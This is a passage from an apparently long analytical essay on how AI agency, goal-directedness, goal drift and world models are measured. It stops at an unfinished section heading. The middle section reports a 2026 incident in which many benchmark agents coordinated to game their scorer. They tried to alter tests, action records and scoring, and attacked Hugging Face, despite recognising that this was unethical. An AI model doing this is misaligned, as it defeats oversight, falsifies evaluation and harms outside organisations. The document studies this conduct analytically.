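In the 90% case, the model policy that predicts best also goes to the cheese 90% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47, which is 0.53 higher than the log₂ ½ = −1 for a blind guess between two options. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19 out of a possible 0.69 for the 80% case. Dividing their figures by 0.69 converts them to bits.

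A mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict what it does. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores a full bit, the same as one that always finds it, because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that putting a minus sign on the avoider's score would distinguish the two.

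Researchers tested the measure in a small simulated world where the system has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the policy more random. It also fell, from 37.8 to 21.4, when they made the goal easier by lengthening the target area from one square to two. Many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing the goal.

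A working thermostat scores well on this measure, though not on the causal one. If it has two options and always picks the one that brings the room closer to the set temperature, it gets 1 bit per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A frozen game player also scores well, and could get almost 5 bits per move when it has 30 legal moves. But because bits add up over decisions, a thermostat that switches a heater correctly a thousand times could get more bits than a chess program does in a game. Totals for systems in different environments therefore don't show which is more of an agent.

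The measure has a more serious weakness for language models. If the set of possible utility functions is rich enough, any system that always responds the same way to the same input counts as perfectly goal-directed toward its own outputs. Measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would therefore reveal almost nothing, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Whoever applies the measure has to choose effects further out in the world, and the score will be misleadingly low if they leave out the effect the system pursues. The score can also change in a new setting, where a system that appeared to seek one thing may turn out to have been seeking something that usually came with it.

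One of their theorems shows that if an agent can influence an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will look at least as goal-directed toward that step as toward the outcome. For example, if an agent can fund a hospital only by making money, observers can't tell from its behaviour in that setting whether money is its final goal or only a means.

### Relative to what?

Both methods leave choices to the person who applies them, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measure of agency must do so. They regroup the conditions set by Barandiaran and his colleagues into four: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt in pursuit of that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

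When someone feels her way with a stick, an observer can treat the stick as part of her or part of her surroundings. Similarly, a researcher can draw the boundary of an artificial agent around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and quantities such as the agent's best policy can change with the boundary. Abel and colleagues can quote Kenton's group on the source of action, because the group says its own test is relative to the variables in the model.

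Goals are the hardest case. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting the room at 20 degrees, and a rock can be described as wanting to roll downhill. It is an established result in reinforcement learning that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome, which means indifference to everything, so behaviour alone never settles what a system values. Adaptation is also hard to judge from behaviour. A frozen policy responds differently to different situations but always the same way to the same situation, so observers may disagree about whether it is adaptive or fixed.

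Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later. Their argument is a strong one against the idea that there is one correct list of all the agents in the world. It weakens the two measures less, because both already require the modeller to state the variables, and experiment or calculation then determines the answer. Speed is also relative to a frame and can still be usefully measured, but physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such a rule for agency.

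Some frames are better than others. Saying that the rock wants to roll downhill doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from gravity. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame, but they don't settle which way is right.

Whether a general agent has arrived could depend on where we draw the system's boundary. One person might count only the language model, another might add its harness, and a third might also include the engineers who restart it and write its tools. The third system will look far more capable than the first. Forecasters need to state which people, if any, they count as part of a general agent.

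### Do language models use their full ability?

Formal measures are hard to apply to a language model, so most of the evidence comes from tests with a goal stated in the prompt. A model that fails such a test may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed their experiments to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

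GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Stacking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17 cm using its full ability, and it builds 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, because it achieved half the improvement over random stacking that it was capable of. Even a model with little ability scores 1 if it uses all of it.

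The tests took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10%, so it helped to measure more than once. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. A third task also required the model to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would fail and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. The last task combined all of this with unknown heights.

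Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's full ability by testing it on each part of a task separately, for instance by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in the separate tests. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

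Most of the models fell short of their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

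The length of the input did not explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when a 15-block tower fell and they could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the tests measured a lasting trait of each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when instructed to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its estimated ability.

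A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a second objective that conflicts with precision, because developers also train models to be brief and to finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare it with how people and animals weigh any task against saving energy. The experiment measured how fully models pursued one stated goal and could not detect any others.

The results are also old by the standards of the field, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. A 2026 follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, first tests an agent's basic abilities, then alters its environment and gives it several goals at once. It also uses probes, simple programs that try to read information out of a network's internal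 activity, to look for the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for the next few steps. The researchers can then check whether the agent's actions make sense given those beliefs, since an agent that walks into a wall may be pursuing its goal but be mistaken about where the wall is.

### Stable preferences, unstable goals

A system might pursue each task persistently and still have no consistent goals of its own. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models' stated preferences are consistent by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes and trying to fit a utility function to the answers. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function fits.

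Because models don't always give the same answer twice, they used a Thurstonian model, in which the value of each outcome varies around an average. In its usual form, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

where μ is an outcome's average value, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the gap between two averages equals the combined variation, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

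Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and concluded that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses their method to study what models prefer in education, and notes that researchers still disagree about whether these systems have values at all.

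Coherent answers are weaker evidence of agency than they may seem. People can hold very consistent opinions about things they never act on, and choosing between two sentences has no consequences for a model. A consistent ranking could also come entirely from training, so it doesn't show that the system formed the ranking itself or could revise it.

Tests of goal drift examine whether a system keeps its goal as it works. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, instructed language models to manage a simulated investment fund with one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more profitable competitors, but no instruction to change its goal.

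The drift score is the share of the budget that the model puts into the right kind of stock without pressure, minus the share it puts there under pressure. If it invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. A score of 1 would be complete drift. The test covered four models from 2024, with 20 runs for each condition. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. The models drifted from both goals, but more toward lower emissions than toward profit, which may reflect a leaning from their training.

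Stronger wording reduced drift significantly in every case. When told that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal", the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. In another version, the models had to make money temporarily and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer they spent making money, the worse they were at switching. Arike and colleagues found evidence that models increasingly copy the pattern of their earlier actions as the record of those actions grows.

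*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which uses the same kind of trading simulation, found that later models resist pressure much better. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal, these models often continued in the same direction instead of correcting it. A person who took over a colleague's job would usually reread the instructions and ask why the portfolio looked wrong. These agents can hold on to a goal against argument, but may still treat a record of past behaviour as a guide to what the goal is. That matters for long projects, in which agents often have to continue another agent's work.

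### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many found a way to exchange messages, and some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. All or nearly all of the rest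 were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answer that would earn a pass. But they didn't think they could use it, because they had read about the benchmark and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got the answer and disqualify them.

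As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, but the agents still spent days trying to get round it. They looked for ways to change the test, the record of their actions and the scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, and much less to steal solutions. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the shared effort and because they tended to help one another.

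We can read "thought" and "concluded" here in Dennett's sense, and on that reading the incident is strong evidence of goal pursuit. An agent with a fixed habit of submitting any answer it found would have submitted this one, but these agents held back because of the consequences they expected. The causal test is meant to detect this kind of sensitivity to consequences, although nobody ran the controlled version, in which the same agents are correctly informed about the scorer. The agents were also flexible in how they pursued their goal. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments starting on 9 July, and when a way into Hugging Face appeared on 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other work to pursue it.

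The investigation had important limits. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to use copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for most of the reading, and found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They had no access to the main research model, and their work did not cover how its training had produced this behaviour.

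### Assigned, learned and chosen goals

The system in the incident may have just been trying very hard to complete its task, as a reader of an investigator's essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum. Communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may have been useful ways to do that. This explanation is simpler than supposing that a group of machines threw off their instructions and chose a purpose of their own.

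Much of the evidence fits, since nearly all the agents' projects led back to passing the test. Some agents seemed to sacrifice themselves by agreeing to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt but gather information for the rest. They often gave up little, because those who recruited them looked for agents with little of their budget left. One agent was told in a message that it had no score to lose.

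But this explanation needs adjusting, because the agents didn't pursue the task as OpenAI had written it. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. An agent that followed those instructions would have tried, failed and reported that the task was impossible. The goal "get a passing score" predicts the agents' behaviour much better. Training that rewards high scores could produce that goal, but the investigators could not establish whether it did. The assigned task also doesn't explain the agents' inclination to help other agents. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain it.

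An assigned goal is the one in the instructions, while a learned goal is the one that training has built into the system's behaviour, and the two can differ. Neither is self-directed. The agents in July formed many subgoals, some of them ambitious, but nothing in the investigation shows them reconsidering whether a passing score was worth having. They recognised that the attack was wrong, but this made little difference to what most of them did. The theorem about means and ends also applies, since an agent that wanted the score for its own sake could have behaved identically to one that wanted it for some further reason.

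Surveys of the field describe the same gap, sometimes too broadly. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) says that current agents depend on goals specified from outside and can't maintain and pursue goals on their own over extended interactions. The first claim is consistent with everything above, if "outside" includes training. The second is hard to reconcile with agents that kept up a joint project for several days without being asked. But those agents were working in a single field, on a problem with a clear pass mark, and they were acting on a mistaken belief about the scorer that none of them managed to correct.

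Someone who accepts the plain explanation can still deny that any current system has goals of its own, but would find it much harder to deny minimal agency, because the explanation depends on it.

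## Which capabilities would a general agent need?

An agent that can work toward a passing score for several days is still far from able to do most kinds of work. Researchers have made many lists of what a general agent would need, and the length of the list affects a forecast. Suppose it needs five advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. If the advances are independent, the chance of getting all five by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If only three are necessary, the chance rises to about 51%.

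### What the lists contain

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a design with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module computes what LeCun called "discomfort" in slides from April 2022. Part of the cost is hard-wired and part is trainable. An actor looks for the best sequence of actions, and a short-term memory stores states of the world along with their costs. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* describes the configurator as the key to handling many tasks with one architecture.

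In a January 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought the models of the time lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and were very good at some things but surprisingly weak at others. He also wanted a system that could come up with its own scientific hypotheses. He said programs could play Go at the level of a world champion, but asked whether one could invent the game. Despite these gaps, he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or between January 2028 and January 2030.

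*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus and David Duvenaud, who had leaned in opposite directions in 2022, both co-wrote it. The paper scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

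The survey by Akinrele and colleagues covers fifteen gaps in five groups: keeping track of a changing situation, pursuing goals, self-monitoring, interacting with an environment, and learning. It summarises other people's research and includes no new tests.

| Candidate | Six-module design (2022) | Hassabis (2025) | Ten abilities (2025) | Fifteen gaps (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Yes, a separate module | No | Commonsense knowledge comes closest | Yes |
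| Planning | Yes, in the actor | Yes, hierarchical planning | Yes, as part of reasoning | Yes |
| Exploration | No separate module | Inventing hypotheses comes closest | Inferring unstated rules from feedback comes closest | Only as part of forming goals |
| Lasting memory | No, short-term only | Yes | Yes, two of the ten | Yes, along with continual learning |
| Goal persistence | The hard-wired cost comes closest | No | No | Yes |
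| Self-monitoring | No separate module | No | No | Yes, three of the fifteen |
| Reliability | No | Yes, as consistency across tasks | Only as avoiding made-up answers | Only as a result of the rest |

Planning is the only candidate that appears in all four columns. A "no" doesn't always mean someone thinks the capability is unimportant, because the lists have different purposes. LeCun was designing a machine, Hassabis was answering an interviewer, and Hendrycks and colleagues were defining a term. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists some of the same capabilities (hierarchical planning, continual learning and reliability) and adds learning from video, data efficiency and generalisation.

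### A test for necessity

It helps to ask of each candidate whether a system could succeed across long, unfamiliar tasks without it or with a substitute. An agent with four months to move a public library to a new building in an unfamiliar town could do without a sense of rhythm, which is part of the hearing score in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework. It would need to keep track of which boxes have been moved, but a spreadsheet may serve as well as a memory.

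Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the abilities that people have, so they deliberately avoid relying on tasks that it could solve by using such substitutes for a missing ability. That makes sense for comparing an AI with a human mind, but it is little help in finding out what the work requires. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes mainly from factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The method depends on differences between people. An ability that all adults had to exactly the same degree would not show up as a factor, no matter how important it was for a job.

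The total score can also mislead because it gives every ability equal weight, although some matter more for work than others. A system that was perfect in everything except memory storage would score 90%, and so would one that was perfect in everything except hearing. Yet deaf people do most kinds of work, while someone who could never store a new memory would struggle to hold almost any job. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but nothing for long-term memory storage.

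*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simple averaging on similar grounds, since a severe deficit in one domain usually impairs a person as a whole. It compares models using several ways of combining the scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. That is too harsh for present purposes, because a system whose only deficit was deafness would also score zero. Neither average can replace a judgement about which abilities the work needs.

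*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework's definition also excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough. A system could therefore score 100% without ever starting a task on its own or seeing one through. The paper also questions whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine.

The framework also leaves out physical skills. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the human model. The agent moving the library could hire people to carry the boxes, but an agent that had to do nearly any task a skilled adult can do, including manual work, would need physical abilities of its own.

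### A theorem about world models

Of the candidate capabilities, a world model has the strongest case for being necessary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Here it means an internal representation that predicts the results of an action.

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Gato, which learned by imitation, is a later example of this approach. But Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain assumptions, any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whether or not anyone intended it to.

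An environment can be described by a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability P for each combination of state, action and next state. For example, suppose a robot presses the button of a faulty lift, and the doors open 30% of the time. Then P = 0.3 for the state "at the lift", the action "press" and the next state "doors open".

The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, observes the state fully, and has a deterministic policy, so it always acts the same way given the same history and goal.

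A simple goal is to be in some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as fetching a trolley, then reaching the lift, then going down. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing the lift or finding an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

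P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

For every goal up to depth n, the agent's failure rate relative to the best agent must be at most δ. If δ = 0.2 and the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

### Reading the model off the behaviour

Richens and colleagues show how an outsider could recover P by giving the agent goals and watching what it does, without looking inside it. For the lift, the procedure works like this:

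1. Choose a number of presses, such as N = 10, and a threshold k, starting at 0.
2. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can start by turning left, in which case the doors must open at most k times in the ten presses. Or it can start by turning right, in which case they must open more than k times.
3. Watch which way it turns.
4. Raise k by one and repeat until the agent switches from right to left.
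5. Divide the value of k at the switch by N to get an estimate of P.

The agent can't influence how often the doors open, so its only real choice is which alternative to bet on. The better bet is "more than k times" when k is low and "at most k times" when k is high. The switch is near the typical number of openings, which is about N × P.

With P = 0.3 and ten presses, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10 = 0.3. The estimate is exact here only because N × P is a whole number. An agent with δ = 0.2 must also switch at k = 3, because taking the worse bet at k = 2 or k = 3 would break its regret bound. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

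In general, the error satisfies

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with N presses has a depth of 2N + 1, since the agent has to return to the lift and see the result each time, after its first turn. For the lift, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Presses | Goal depth n | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.162 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
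| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Longer goals allow a more precise estimate of the agent's model, even when the agent performs poorly. With goals of depth 2,001, an agent that may do only a tenth as well as the best possible one still reveals the lift's behaviour to within 0.046. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs an accurate model to pursue long goals, even if it often fails.

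Rare events are an exception. If the lift catches fire once in 1,000 presses, then with 100 presses and δ = 0.2 the error could be as large as 0.0035, more than three times the true probability. A competent agent could therefore assume that the lift never catches fire. An agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still lack knowledge that matters a great deal in a project lasting months.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the procedure still worked. Because the agents were built with explicit world models,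 the experiment checked the recovery method but didn't test whether agents without built-in models acquire them.

### Why one step ahead is not enough

The result does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next state. Suppose the library has two lifts and the agent wants one to open on the next press. It only needs to know which lift is more likely to open. It would make the same choice if the lifts opened 70% and 20% of the time or 7% and 2% of the time, so nobody could work out the probabilities from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all such one-step goals while its policy gives no information about any particular transition probability.

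Goals with several steps are different because the agent has to compare combinations of chances. To choose between "at most three openings in ten" and "more than three", the agent has to act as though it knew roughly how good this lift is, not just that it is better than the other one.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the assumptions that the agent acts deterministically and can observe everything. For partly random agents, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that flipped a coin between the two bets would do at least half as well as the best agent without knowing anything about the lift. He also showed that a deterministic agent needs to be competent only at goals with two alternative sequences, a much smaller set than the original proof used, and that the error then shrinks faster as goals get longer.

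The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world. The optimal agent in this proof also moves at random after its first choice, which works only because slowness isn't penalized. Cifuentes accepts that the result might fail under a time limit, which nearly every real job has.

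### What the theorem leaves open

The agent's world model could be implicit in its policy, since the theorem doesn't require it to be a separate part of the system. Similarly, a native speaker of English may be unable to state the rules of its grammar, but a linguist can reconstruct many of them by asking the speaker which sentences sound right. The proof shows only that the policy contains the information, so the agent may not even use it to plan.

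Developers also don't have to build a world model in, because the theorem applies to any competent agent, however it was trained. If Gato's successors became general enough by imitation alone, they too would contain world models. Richens and colleagues think their result favours designs with explicit models, because these can tackle the learning problem directly and are easier to inspect. That may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

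The theorem also can't be used to determine whether a language model has a good enough world model. It shows that a competent agent has a world model, so someone must first establish that the language model is competent. The real world doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions well, because some states can't be reached again. For example, lifts wear out, and a librarian who resigns may never return.

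The result gives some support to sceptics who doubt that a general agent is near, because it means that building an agent that can handle a domain is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that domain. Where a good model is out of reach, Richens and colleagues expect that agents will have to learn as they go, at a speed limited by how fast they can interact with the world. But the theorem doesn't imply that learning such models is slow or needs a new kind of system.

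### LeCun's objection to language models

*From Tokens to States* (2026) summarises LeCun's argument that language models can't plan because they predict tokens and not states of the world. He considers the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which is at the centre of his design, the right alternative. Wollowski's lecture slides, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2024), quote LeCun's view that language models are "not anywhere close to human intelligence".

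A JEPA turns each observation into a compact representation and learns to predict the representation of the next one. In a video of a street, it can predict where the cars will be and ignore the leaves, whereas a system that predicts every pixel has to guess how each leaf will move. A JEPA also risks what researchers call collapse, in which it learns to represent everything in the same way, making prediction easy but useless.

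*From Tokens to States* replies that LeCun confuses a model's interface with what is inside it. Researchers trained a language model called OthelloGPT on moves from the board game Othello and found the state of the board in its internal activity, and chess models have given similar results. The paper also argues that a language model plans further ahead when it writes out intermediate reasoning. On this view, JEPA is the far end of a range that includes language models, rather than a rival approach.

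The board-game evidence is a good answer to the claim that a system trained on tokens can represent only tokens. It is weaker evidence of a world model in the theorem's sense. Richens and colleagues distinguish between representing the current state and predicting how an action will change it, and they classify this kind of finding as representing the current state. Othello is also a tiny closed world with fixed rules, unlike a town whose library needs moving.

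The theorem offers a stronger reply to LeCun. It implies that a language-model agent competent at enough long goals would contain a world model, no matter what its developers had trained it to predict. So only the agent's competence, not its kind of training, can settle whether it has one. The attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to maintain that language models can't plan at all. But the agents were mistaken about the scorer, so they were badly wrong about the part of their surroundings that mattered most to them.

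LeCun's own approach has yet to produce anything like a general agent. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which he co-authored, presents a JEPA that learns stably from raw pixels. It has only 15 million weights, plans up to 48 times faster than models built on much larger pretrained networks, and is competitive with them on a range of simple control tasks. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the planning performance of earlier JEPA models as "promising yet still limited".

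Robots benefit from faster planning. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one JEPA model takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable model that generates pixels takes about four minutes. Planning at 16 seconds per action is still too slow for tasks such as catching a falling box.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) points out that LeCun's design has nowhere to keep facts long term. They must either go into the world model's weights, where changing them requires retraining, or stay in a short-term store and disappear when it is cleared. The paper accepts that LeCun set out to design a learning system, not a memory for long-running agents. But a general agent would need both the ability to learn and a long-term memory.

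### The other candidates

A general agent must be able to plan, in the sense of acting now for the sake of results weeks later. It needn't reason everything out beforehand, because a well-trained policy could contain many good habits. Hierarchical planning, which breaks a task into smaller tasks, is almost unavoidable when the task is unfamiliar. An agent with ten options at each of 50 steps faces 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. If it can split the job into five independent stages of ten steps each, there are only 5 × 10¹⁰. The plan can be kept in a written to-do list, so the hierarchy need not be inside the network.

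Sustained agency requires goal persistence by definition, but a harness can easily provide a partial substitute by repeating the original instructions to the model at every step. This doesn't help if the model misreads them, or if the goal needs reinterpreting, for example because the new building has turned out to be too small. The ability to form goals, which Akinrele and colleagues include among the gaps, is necessary only for a self-directed agent, not for one whose owner supplies the goal.

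Reliability results from an agent's other capabilities, and the amount required depends on the job. Suppose moving the library takes 300 steps, any of which can ruin the project if it goes wrong, and the agent gets each right 99% of the time. It will finish successfully only 5% of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the figure rises to 74%, which is why self-monitoring matters. Software tests, a second AI system or people can do some of this checking, but an agent that needs people to check its work isn't working without help. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview quoted in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* that if AI's economic impact turned out to be disappointing, the most likely reason would be that people still had to double-check everything.

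A general agent must retain information, but not necessarily in the way people do. Akinrele and colleagues consider it a limitation that current systems mostly store their memories outside the model. By the necessity test, the location doesn't matter if the agent can retrieve the right note when it needs it. Skills are harder to store as notes than facts are. A worker who has packed 1,000 boxes is faster and makes fewer mistakes, but much of that improvement would be hard to write down. One of the main disagreements about continual learning is whether notes can substitute for such improvement or the agent's weights have to change.

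In unfamiliar work, nothing can fully replace exploration. The librarians can tell the agent what they know, but nobody may know that the new building's back door is too narrow for the shelves until someone measures it. The agent also has to learn such things without much trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league at the video game StarCraft II after imitating 971,000 human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. That much practice is possible in a game that a computer can run repeatedly, but the agent will move this library only once.

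## Can current systems learn what an unfamiliar situation requires?

An agent that moves a library has to learn as it goes. On the first morning it may discover that the lift sticks and that only one librarian understands the old catalogue. It needs those facts the same morning, and again three months later when it plans the final loads. The agent therefore needs both learning within an episode, which means working out what a new situation requires soon enough to act on it, and lasting learning, which means keeping the benefit for later work. AI systems got much better at learning within an episode during 2026, but there is less evidence that they can retain what they learn.

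### Games without instructions

The clearest evidence on learning within an episode comes from puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's co-founder, AI researcher François Chollet, proposed in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how many it already has.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A language model gets a short prompt that says it is playing a game and its goal is to win, and explains how to submit a move. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. The first level is easy and shows the player how the game responds, while later levels combine rules the player has already met.

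The games' designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs.

To do well, a player has to explore, build a model that predicts what each action will do, infer the goal, and plan a route to it. These capabilities are among those listed as necessary for a general agent, though the games test them in a very small world. Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, using half to test companies' models and half for its competition.

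### How the score works

The score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

A system's score is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the system's number of actions. Thinking does not lower the score. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. ARC Prize ends the attempt at five times the baseline. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus.

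Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. The total score is the average over all the games. A total of 25% can therefore mean that a system finished every level but took twice as many actions as people did, or that it played efficiently but finished only a few levels.

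Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out those who gave up.

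Commentators have often overlooked that the average person may score low on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scores 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but it worked from the official records of play, and we would expect a low average if many testers didn't finish.

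### From half a percent to nearly everything

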